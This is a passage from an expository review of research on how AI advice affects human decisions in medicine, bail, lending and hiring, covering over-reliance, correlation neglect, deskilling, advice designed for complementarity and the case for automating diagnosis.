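| Not rating an aneurysm-free scan as clear, inexperienced readers | 37% | 77% |
| The same, moderately experienced readers | 40% | 53% |
| The same, very experienced readers | 37% | 37% |
| Missing a breast cancer that the AI missed (median reader) | 29% | 61% |
| Misjudging the cause of breathing failure | 27% | 38% |

Each of the first three rows is based on only 30 readings, so experience may appear protective only by chance. The breast-screening test deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but its result still shows that an AI can mislead people when it marks nothing. A reader may take the absence of a mark as a sign that the image is clear.

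Jabbour and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that wrong advice causes errors. Biased predictions increased errors by 11 percentage points (plus or minus about 4), while the ordinary model's predictions reduced them by about 3. On these figures, the advice would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of cases got biased predictions.

### Did explanations protect the clinicians?

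Jabbour and colleagues randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see image-based explanations along with the predictions. With the biased model, the error rate was 36% for clinicians who saw explanations and 38% for those who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so the explanations might have prevented more than half of the harm from the biased model or none of it.

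According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a doctor who sees a highlighted patch of bone still has to work out how it relates to a pneumonia diagnosis. That is harder than spotting an explanation that contradicts itself, as loan officers did in the Chinese microlending experiment.

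### Why people sometimes cling to their own answers instead

The mammogram readers seem to have behaved very differently from the doctors in some of the clinical studies discussed earlier, who mostly kept their first answers when the AI disagreed. Those doctors recorded an answer before seeing the advice, while the mammogram readers could see the AI's suggestion as they worked.

The order in which people see information may well affect how much they defer to an AI. A researcher quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Physicians did too, especially when they saw a language model's explanation first.

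Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice also carries a risk, because people tend to adjust too little from an initial answer (anchoring) and to favor evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). Goh and colleagues suggested that this might be one reason GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnoses in their trial, but Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test that explanation.

### When the results contradict the AI

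*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop following a wrong AI once they saw what happened to their patients. The participants were 223 people on an online survey platform who said they were physicians. For each of 60 fictional patients, they decided whether to give a new drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

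| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works:** share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug is useless:** share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, about 5 more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients would have recovered if they had been treated as often as the others.

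The physicians' decisions made that mistake harder to notice. Because they gave an effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group should have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who looked only at recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. The physicians had to compare treated patients across the two groups to see the error.

This can't explain the second experiment, where the drug made no difference to recoveries and the gap between the two ratings was just as large. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how well a treatment works when they often give it and patients often recover. The physicians in the "highly sensitive" group saw about twice as many treated patients recover because they had treated about twice as many.

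All the physicians saw the AI's labels, so the study can't show how they would have done without the labels. Their belief that a useless drug worked may have had little to do with AI, since earlier research found the same illusion when most patients get better anyway. Only the difference of about 20 points between the two groups of patients suggests that the AI had an effect.

Even that difference may be partly reasonable. The researchers gave no information about how reliable the classifications were. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients from one group and 17 from the other, and in groups that small the recovery rates would often differ by 14 points or more by chance. A physician who initially trusted the AI could reasonably have still trusted it somewhat after 60 patients. The study is good evidence that a label can keep influencing physicians after they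 see contrary results, but weaker evidence that they reasoned badly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Accurate advice can also do harm if people misjudge how much of it is new. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A shadow appears on the scans of 70% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't, so it is 70 times as common in people with the disease. A doctor sees the shadow, and then an AI flags the patient too. The probability of disease depends on where the AI's flag came from:

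- **The shadow alone:** the odds are 1/999 × 70 ≈ 0.07, which is a probability of 6.5%.
- **The shadow and an independent flag that is equally informative:** the odds are 1/999 × 70 × 70 ≈ 4.9, or 83%.
- **The shadow and a flag based on the same shadow:** the flag adds nothing, so the probability is still 6.5%.

Amin and colleagues use the first two figures to show how valuable independent advice can be. But a doctor may mistake the third case for the second, and would then expect 83 out of 100 such patients to have the disease, when only 6 or 7 do. This kind of double counting is called correlation neglect.

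Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment discounted the AI's evidence. A doctor in this example who applied the weights estimated in that experiment would arrive at about 23%, which is still more than three times the correct probability.

Usually only part of the AI's information is old. Amin and colleagues describe the net effect of advice as a balance between two quantities:

reduction in loss = v(A | H) − cost of misuse

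The effect of advice on a person's decisions equals the value of the AI's information to that person, as defined earlier, minus what the person loses by using it imperfectly. Advice makes decisions worse when this loss is larger than the value. The formula holds for squared error and some other common measures of loss.

They then work out the result for someone who estimates a quantity and ignores overlap completely. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so higher is better. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the person's expected squared error with the AI's advice is

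1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

If nothing overlapped, the error would be 1/T. The second term is the price of overlap. For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and λ is 0.7, the errors are:

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 |

The weakest AI makes the person's judgement slightly worse. The AI that is as good as the person produces complementarity. The strongest AI would do better alone than with the person. If less than half of the AI's information were old, even a weak AI would help this person.

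The AI's information overlaps less with the person's if the AI gets a source that the person lacks, such as a new sensor. Improving the model doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it learns more from the same kinds of source, such as scans that the radiologist has also read, it picks up information the person already has and information that is new to them in about the same proportions as before.

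This is theory, and the size of the harm in practice depends on how strongly people neglect overlap. Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people did neglect it, including in financial decisions. The best evidence on AI advice is still the chest X-ray experiment.

### Giving more weight to risk

A judge deciding on release must weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, and a risk score measures only the risk. A score could therefore improve a judge's predictions but make the decisions worse. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 members of the American public. About half considered pretrial release, and the others considered government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes but also need to be repaid.

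A score could lead someone to detain a defendant by making them think the defendant is more dangerous or by making them care more about danger. Asking people for their risk estimates before they decide would separate these effects, but it would also draw the attention of everyone, including those who hadn't seen a score, to risk.

Green and Chen avoided this problem by randomly assigning a quarter of the participants to predict risk and the rest to make decisions. Half of each group saw the score, a percentage with no suggested decision. The researchers then used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate what the decision-makers believed, and compared decisions at the same level of estimated risk.

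The scores made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they acted on those predictions. In the pretrial task, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced the aid given by 8.3%. Both figures come from simulations that compare participants' behavior with what would have happened if the scores had only improved predictions.

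Whether these decisions were worse depends on what the decision-maker should aim for. Someone who thinks the government lends too freely would welcome fewer loans. But a government that introduced the scores to make predictions more accurate would have unintentionally changed its lending policy.

The pretrial result might also have arisen without any change in people's priorities. People who don't see a score probably disagree more about each defendant's risk, so their average prediction is a poorer guide to what any one of them believes. That alone would make their decisions look less closely tied to risk. A score that brought their estimates closer together could therefore make them seem more sensitive to risk. The loan result is harder to explain this way because participants rejected more applicants at every level of risk.

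Real officials may also behave differently from the public. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a well-off one. The experiment didn't measure the judges' own risk estimates, so it can't show whether the assessment changed their priorities or only their predictions.

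*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of real discussions between caseworkers, who disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. A score may therefore draw attention to risk in a few cases and have little effect on the rest. Unlike participants in online studies, professionals also have personal reasons to follow or ignore advice. For example, judges may want protection from blame, and doctors face the threat of malpractice claims.

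### Losing skill

Unlike these problems, which arise while a person is using the AI, deskilling appears when the AI is absent. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for spotting growths.

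| | Before routine AI use | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to manage without help. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

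But nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. Sánchez points out that the fall could reflect a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients. The mix is a particular concern because the AI was available for other patients during the second period. If doctors tended to use it for people who were more likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen in the remaining group even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

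Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark and become less watchful without one, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study can't show which of these happened or how long the effect lasts. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months, then measure how well they all perform without it.

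The loss also has to be weighed against what the AI adds when it is on. The smaller of the two gains in the randomised trials described earlier was 9 points. With that gain when the AI is on and a loss of 6 points when it is off, a clinic that used the AI in more than about 40% of examinations would still find adenomas in more patients overall. This is a rough guide, because the figures come from different hospitals and the gain might shrink if the doctors' own skills continued to decline.

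Sánchez searched for more studies in July and August 2026 and found no others that directly measured how well doctors perform without AI after they have been exposed to it. The colonoscopy result is therefore a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI advice generally erodes skill.

Some forms of advice may teach people instead. Participants in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed learned about the AI, but that doesn't show they became better at the task. An AI could also teach medical knowledge directly, if its material is good enough. Sánchez cites an evaluation in which experts judged 56% of GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. Newer models may well do better. To find out whether their advice teaches doctors anything lasting, researchers would have to test the doctors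 without AI before and after a period of using it.

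## How can advice be designed for the quality of the final decision?

Suppose a developer can give a person one of two AIs to advise on yes-or-no cases. Working alone, the person gets 80 out of 100 cases right. When the AI disagrees, the person accepts its answer 70% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong.

| | AI X | AI Y |
|---|---|---|
| AI right where the person alone is right (80 cases) | 78 | 68 |
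| AI right where the person alone is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 16 |
| AI alone | 88 | 84 |
| Person with AI | 86.6 | 88.8 |

With X, the person keeps the 78 right answers that match X's advice and 80% of the 2 right answers that X contradicts, and corrects 70% of the 10 errors that X catches. The total is 78 + 1.6 + 7 = 86.6 right answers. With Y, it is 68 + 9.6 + 11.2 = 88.8. Y is less accurate than X but catches more of this person's mistakes, so the team does better with Y than with X, and also better than X alone.

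X becomes the better advisor if the person accepts wrong advice more than 42% of the time. At 50%, the team gets 86.0 right with X and 85.2 with Y, because Y disputes 12 of the person's right answers and X disputes only 2. A developer who doesn't know how people respond to advice can't tell which of these AIs is the better advisor.

### Training on the team's errors

During training, developers could penalise errors in the person's final decision instead of the model's own errors. Researchers call this training on team loss, and it requires a model of the person as well as of the task.

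Bansal and colleagues, who compared AI advice to doubles tennis, used a very simple model of the person. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and working a case out unaided costs λ points of effort. A rational person with accuracy a then accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence is at least

a − λ/(1 + β)

The threshold is 75% if the person is always right, a mistake loses 1 point and the effort deducts half a point. Training on team loss concentrates on recommendations above that threshold.

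The researchers tested this without human users, on two artificial datasets and four real ones (two on credit, one on reoffending and one on hospital deaths). The team's expected score rose on most of the datasets, but when the researchers scored each decision simply as right or wrong, the score fell on all four real ones. The expected score goes up when a model becomes surer of a right answer, even if the person would have accepted that answer anyway. On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the person had to make all the decisions. The team then scored 0.50 points per case, compared with about 0.575 with the ordinary model.

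The idea was sound, but the method often failed to improve decisions, even for an imaginary user who behaved as assumed. Bansal and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous for real people to accept every confident recommendation without thinking, since an AI can fail in unexpected ways.

### Advising on the cases that advice will change

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) make fewer assumptions about the person. They ask what the person would decide without a recommendation, and whether the person would follow one. A recommendation changes the decision only if the person follows it and would otherwise have decided differently. The designer should therefore choose recommendations for their effect in those cases, even if this makes the recommendations less accurate in other cases.

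They tested this with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the role and the applicant's personality type. Participants knew the role, and the algorithm's only input was the type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Someone who made the best use of either the role or the type alone would have got 76% of decisions right.

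A "predictive" algorithm gave the most accurate recommendation for each type. It recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of them were good. But some of these were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway, and most of the type E applicants for the other two roles were bad. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended against hiring type E, on the assumption that participants would still hire the engineers. The researchers also tested a version of each algorithm that made no recommendation for some types.

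| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, sometimes withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary, sometimes withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |

People achieved complementarity with three of the four algorithms. With the fourth, the predictive algorithm, they only matched what it could have done alone, and they overrode it less often than the others. A manager who chose the system people followed most often would therefore have chosen the one with the worst results.

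The winning algorithm made a recommendation for every applicant, although McDowell describes its recommendations as selective. The gain came from changing what it recommended. An ideal user would have done best with the complementary algorithm that sometimes withheld its recommendation, making only one mistake in 25. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler version, and McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that complicated rules are harder to use.

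This is good evidence from human users that the most accurate recommendations aren't always the most useful, but the researchers designed the game to make that possible. They knew exactly what information participants had, and that engineers were the easy cases. Participants could also see a chart of how role and type determined quality, and an explanation of the algorithm. A hospital would have to learn which cases its doctors find easy, and the doctors would have no such chart.

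McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest a method for designers who have only records of people's unaided decisions. These designers can assume that people are more willing to accept advice when they would otherwise be wrong, and train the algorithm on people's mistakes. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed give this assumption some support, since doctors accepted contrary advice more often when their first answer was wrong.

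### Counting the cost of a disagreement

Advice also takes time to consider, especially when it contradicts what the person thinks. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, proposed including this cost in the AI's training. Their later paper, *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), gives the expected loss from a contrary recommendation as

p × (loss from the AI's answer) + (1 − p) × (loss from the person's answer) + α

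Here p is the chance that the person accepts the recommendation, and α is the loss added by considering it. If the AI makes no recommendation, the loss is the loss from the person's own answer. So the AI should make a recommendation only if p times the reduction in loss from accepting it is greater than α.

Suppose the AI disagrees with a doctor on a yes-or-no case and has a 70% chance of being right. The doctor then has a 30% chance of being right, so accepting the advice would reduce the risk of an error by 40 percentage points. If a disagreement is a tenth as bad as an error, α is 0.10. The AI should give the advice if the doctor has a 50% chance of accepting it, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 is more than α, but not if the chance is 20%, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is less.

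The researchers tested a value-based advisor on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one test, the person was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI 78%. The ordinary AI's advice made the results worse even when disagreements carried no penalty, while the value-based advisor either improved them or did not make them worse. In another test, the doctor diagnosed 90% of men and 60% of women correctly, but was 97.5% confident about both. The value-based advisor learned to give advice only in cases where it was more accurate and more confident, as this doctor was more likely to accept that advice.

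Wolczynski and colleagues simulated all these doctors and lenders, basing their behaviour on earlier research into how confidence affects advice-taking. The study did not test whether real professionals would respond in the same way.

### Keeping the person's trust

The person in the opening example might come to distrust AI Y, which disputes 12 right answers in every 100 cases. If the person then accepted only 56% of Y's correct advice instead of 70%, Y would lose its advantage over X. An AI that specialises in the person's weak points may seem unreliable to them, because it does badly on the cases they can judge for themselves.

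In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) try to avoid this with two models. They train an "aligned" model to agree with people on cases where they are confident, and a "complementary" model to be right on cases where they are unsure. For each case, the person sees the recommendation of whichever model is more confident.

In this model of trust, a confident person ignores the AI. An unsure person follows it with a probability that depends on how often it agrees with them when they are confident. If the AI disagrees with them in 30% of those cases, they follow it 70% of the time when unsure.

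The researchers tested the pair of models on images of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| What the AI was trained to do | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Agree with people who are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
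| Maximise the team's accuracy with one model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switch between agreeing and helping | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 9% over standard AI, from 69.1% to 75.1%, which is 6 percentage points. The last column comes from simulated decisions, although the researchers built the simulation from real people's answers and confidence on 500 images.

The 6-point gain is also weak evidence that managing trust works. The two models together were right 82.6% of the time, so their advice was much more accurate than the standard AI's, and that alone could explain much of the gain. The team would have done even better by accepting every answer. The simulated people also followed exactly the theory of trust that the system was designed for. A fairer test would compare how real people perform with advice from this system and with advice from a single, equally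 accurate model.

In the third row, the model trained to help unsure people was 9 points less accurate than the standard AI, yet the simulated team did slightly better with it.

### Showing advice only when it should help

A designer can change when people see a recommendation rather than the recommendation itself. Noti and Chen ran the main experiment on such selective advice, with 1,096 online participants. Each participant estimated how likely each of 50 defendants was to break the terms of pretrial release. A separate program then compared this estimate with the algorithm's to determine whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate. Participants who saw it could revise their own.

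The program had learned when to show advice from 6,250 predictions that 250 other people had made in an earlier experiment. The researchers knew what each defendant had done, so they could train the program on whether the algorithm or the person had been closer. In the new experiment, the program showed advice in 37% of cases, and its choice to show or withhold it was right 74% of the time.

Noti and Chen compared this learned policy with four alternatives, including a perfect policy that used the defendant's actual behavior to decide when to show advice. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared error. For example, someone who estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who then breaks the terms has an error of 0.7 and scores 0.51. For the error rates, they counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction of high risk.

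| When people saw advice | Average score | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| When the perfect policy chose | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with selective advice, who did better than people with constant advice. On a second measure, which uses the error without squaring it, people with selective advice beat the algorithm, 0.622 to about 0.60. Noti and Chen conclude that the two performed on par. The perfect policy shows how much better selection could get, but no real policy can reach its score because nobody knows in advance what a defendant will do.

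Selective advice also changed the kind of mistake people made. About 33% of the defendants broke the terms of their release, so the rates in the table imply roughly 102 fewer false positives and 31 more false negatives per 1,000 defendants than with constant advice. Selective advice is better unless missing a violation is more than about three times as bad as wrongly predicting one. Many judges might think it is, so the higher average score isn't enough to determine which policy a court should prefer.

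Constant advice also made people's estimates more like the algorithm's. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero. People without advice did so in 10.5% of cases, and were more accurate than usual in those cases. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost never did, while those with selective advice did so in 11% of cases. Constant advice may therefore gradually eliminate what people can add to the algorithm's estimates.

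### Do people listen more to advice they see less often?

Noti and Chen's participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when the learned policy showed it, compared with 31% when they always saw it. Among participants who got advice at random, those who happened to see less of it were also more likely to follow it, so the policy's choice of better moments doesn't fully explain the difference.

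But some people may want advice every time. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 participants, who each made eight decisions about personal finance. About half of them got no advice on two of the first six decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two.

| Accepted advice on the last two decisions | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
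|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses is unlikely to be due to chance, although the fall among non-experts could be. The researchers think that people who already have a firm opinion find it tiring to weigh the AI's advice, so they pay more attention to it when they get it less often. The researchers cite a study of radiologists in which two of three departments found weighing the AI's output so burdensome that they stopped using it.

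Another possible explanation is that self-rated experts became less receptive because the AI kept disputing good answers. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group got a recommendation that was always correct but often pointless, because each task had two equally good options and the AI recommended whichever one the participant hadn't chosen. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality here, since switching from one good option to the other didn't improve the decision. The researchers found some evidence that the experts' accuracy improved, but they describe it as exploratory.

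A designer could also let people ask for advice when they want it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares letting people choose when to see information with having a program show it only when the predicted reduction in their errors is large enough. In two user studies, the program could produce better results than people's own choices, but its advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason is that people follow information less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

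### Letting the AI decide some cases

With deferral, the AI decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person, so nobody has to judge the AI's advice. Suppose an AI gets 57 of 60 routine cases and 26 of 40 unusual ones right, while a person gets 48 and 32 right. Alone, the AI would get 83 of the 100 cases right and the person 80. If the AI decides the routine cases and the person decides the unusual ones, they get 57 + 32 = 89 right.

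Wolczynski and colleagues (2022) point out that designers of advice, unlike designers of deferral systems, need to predict whether people will accept the advice and how long they will spend on disagreements. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best way to divide cases between AI and people in a deferral system is also the best policy for giving advice if people follow every recommendation and handle the remaining cases as they would have without the AI. In their experiment, people often overrode the algorithm designed on that assumption, the predictive one that sometimes withheld its recommendation. It came third out of five, behind both complementary algorithms.

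## Is complementarity the right goal when the AI is better alone?

Sometimes an AI is so much better at a task than the people it advises that they would do best to copy its answers. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI alone was better than the human alone, human-AI pairs did clearly worse on average than the AI alone. Anyone who insists on a human decision in that situation accepts extra mistakes and has to explain what benefit justifies them.

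The gap can be very large in medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work through a case like a panel of doctors. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

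### What the doctors could and couldn't do

The consultations were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then types questions and orders tests. A language model that has the full case file reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for, and generates a plausible result if the file doesn't include the test. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

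The 21 doctors in that version could take as long and order as many tests as they liked, but they couldn't use search engines, other online sources or language models. The researchers ruled these out because the published cases are online and the doctors could have looked up the answers. The doctors got 20% of the cases right.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that real doctors have textbooks, colleagues and feedback, and that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 study let doctors use reference materials, which closed less than a quarter of their gap with the AI. But the doctors still worked alone, and the comparison didn't include teams of specialists. A generalist who met one of these very hard cases would normally refer the patient to a specialist, so 36% is a poor estimate of what a good hospital would achieve.

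That objection is weaker for the emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports on a separate study in which an OpenAI model also did better than physicians, reaching a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

Microsoft tested MAI-DxO and doctors separately, so the scores don't show how well doctors would do with the AI's advice. They do give a rough idea of how much the doctors could add. The next table assumes that the doctors' errors are independent of the AI's.

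| Per 100 cases | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the doctor is right | 6 | 9 |
| Both are right | 30 | 38 |
| Neither is right | 11 | 11 |
| Best possible score from choosing between them | 89 | 89 |

Suppose a doctor corrects every AI mistake they can, but keeps their own wrong answer in a fifth of the cases that only the AI gets right. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains 6 correct diagnoses on the very hard cases and loses about 11, so it does worse. On the emergency cases it gains 9 and loses 8, so it does slightly better. In the four clinical studies where Campagner and colleagues found that the pair did worse than the AI, doctors who had the wrong answer kept it at least 59% of the time when the AI was right.

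The real room for improvement may be smaller, because cases that are hard for the AI are probably hard for doctors too. It could be larger if a doctor and the AI can discuss a case and reach an answer that neither had at first.

### The case for automation

The simplest response is to let the AI decide wherever it is reliably better. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, GPT-4 did much better alone than the doctors who used it. If gaps like that persist with real patients, some people will get the wrong diagnosis only because a doctor had the final say.

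Automation could also reach patients who have no specialist to see. Dominic King, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, called the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in healthcare, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). In the earlier version of the study, running the AI cost about 15 cents a case, not counting the tests it ordered. Whether a specialist with AI would do even better doesn't matter for a patient who would otherwise wait a year to see one.

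The AI's lead may also grow. Сизов reports that much of the improvement in the study came from stronger underlying models, so a doctor who adds something to today's system may have less to add to the next one.

It is hard to show that an AI is reliably better. Every patient in the very hard cases was sick, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. For example, in a clinic where 100 patients have a serious disease and 900 don't, an AI that diagnoses 83 of the 100 correctly might also find a serious disease in 45 (5%) of the others. A test with only sick patients would miss all 45 mistakes. The emergency cases are more typical, but a simulation still can't show what happens to patients after the diagnosis.

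The selective labels problem makes the evidence even harder to get in bail cases. An AI can also become less useful when conditions change, as the Zhejiang lender's model did after the cap on interest rates.

The case for automation is strongest where the right answer becomes known soon after the decision, whatever that decision was. Even there, an institution should keep sending a random sample of cases to people working without the AI. Otherwise it will have no way of noticing if the AI stops outperforming them.

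Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. That should help show whether the AI alone does better than doctors with real patients. As EconoTimes describes it, the study won't show how well doctors do when they have the AI's advice.

### Dividing the work

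Splitting cases between the AI and people keeps human judgement where it helps and avoids the misuse of advice. But it only works if people do better than the AI on some cases. The AI's own uncertainty is not enough to identify those cases.

Suppose MAI-DxO hands a doctor the 20 cases in 100 where its confidence is lowest, and would have got 8 of them right itself. The number of correct diagnoses per 100 would fall from 83 to 80 if the doctor were a generalist who got only 5 right, and rise to 87 if the doctor were a specialist who got 12 right. Hospitals considering deferral need to know how well their doctors do on the cases the AI would hand over.

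Dividing each case into subtasks may be more promising. The OpenAI model in the emergency study worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out. Microsoft's simulation supplied examination findings already written in clinical language, but with a real patient, someone has to feel the abdomen and notice that the patient winces. A doctor could examine the patient, the AI could suggest questions and propose a diagnosis, and the doctor and patient could then choose a treatment.

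This division between doctor and AI makes sense given their current abilities, but an AI that can interpret video and sound would need less help with the examination. The division also creates a weak point, because the AI's diagnosis can only be as good as the findings the doctor records.

### Keeping the person in charge

Augmentation might be enough for someone who wants a person to keep the final say. If advice raised generalists' accuracy on the very hard cases from 36% to 65%, their patients would get 29 more correct diagnoses per 100 such cases than they do now. The doctor could also stop absurd recommendations that are too rare to affect an average score much. Where the law requires a human decision, as the next section discusses, augmentation may be the most useful goal available.

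But those patients would also get 18 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 than the AI alone would have given them, a loss that a hospital hides if it reports only the 29. That loss might be worth accepting for another benefit, such as having a person who can explain the decision and answer for it.

Others would keep aiming for complementarity, because people can have information that the model lacks. Someone who is worse than the model overall can still help. For example, a doctor could learn something relevant by talking to a patient, just as participants in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment on house prices had a photograph of the house that the model didn't have.

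This is a good reason to keep pursuing complementarity where the person really has information the AI lacks. It is a weaker reason where both have the same file, since people's feeling that they know better is not evidence that they do. The chest X-ray experiment showed that even real extra information doesn't guarantee success.

People also bring values to a decision. A test of accuracy may count a deliberate choice, such as Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants, as a mistake. The person and the AI together may then look worse than the AI alone because they were pursuing a different goal.

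### Does having several goals require a human?

Accuracy is rarely the only goal, as the earlier examples from bail, sentencing and lending show. In medicine, too, a cancer patient may prefer a treatment with fewer side effects even if it means a shorter life. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical diagnostic system would have to consider invasiveness, discomfort, delay and which tests are available locally, as well as accuracy and cost.

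This shows that standalone accuracy is an incomplete measure, but it doesn't follow that a person has to decide. An AI can be designed to minimise a loss that includes several goals. If a legislature says how much worse it is to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who is arrested again, software can apply that ratio to every defendant. Judges who each apply their own ratio will treat similar people differently, and the public will find it hard to see or challenge the ratios they use.

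People aren't necessarily better than AI at decisions that involve subjective factors. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow at Beth Israel Deaconess, explained why a reasoning model did significantly better than humans at managing a patient's care. He said managing care is probably more complex than diagnosis, because it involves subjective factors and context.

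The argument from values is stronger when nobody can write the values down in advance. Suppose surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving five years from 70% to 80%, but means months of painful recovery. Even if those figures are accurate, whether she should have the surgery depends on how she weighs survival against pain. The argument therefore supports asking the patient, not letting a doctor override the AI based on the doctor's own preferences.

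A person might also be owed a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A defendant may want to explain himself to someone who can understand him, change the outcome and be held responsible for it. These reasons still seem to matter even if the software makes 3% fewer mistakes. But a defendant also has a complaint if a judge wrongly detains him when the software would have released him.

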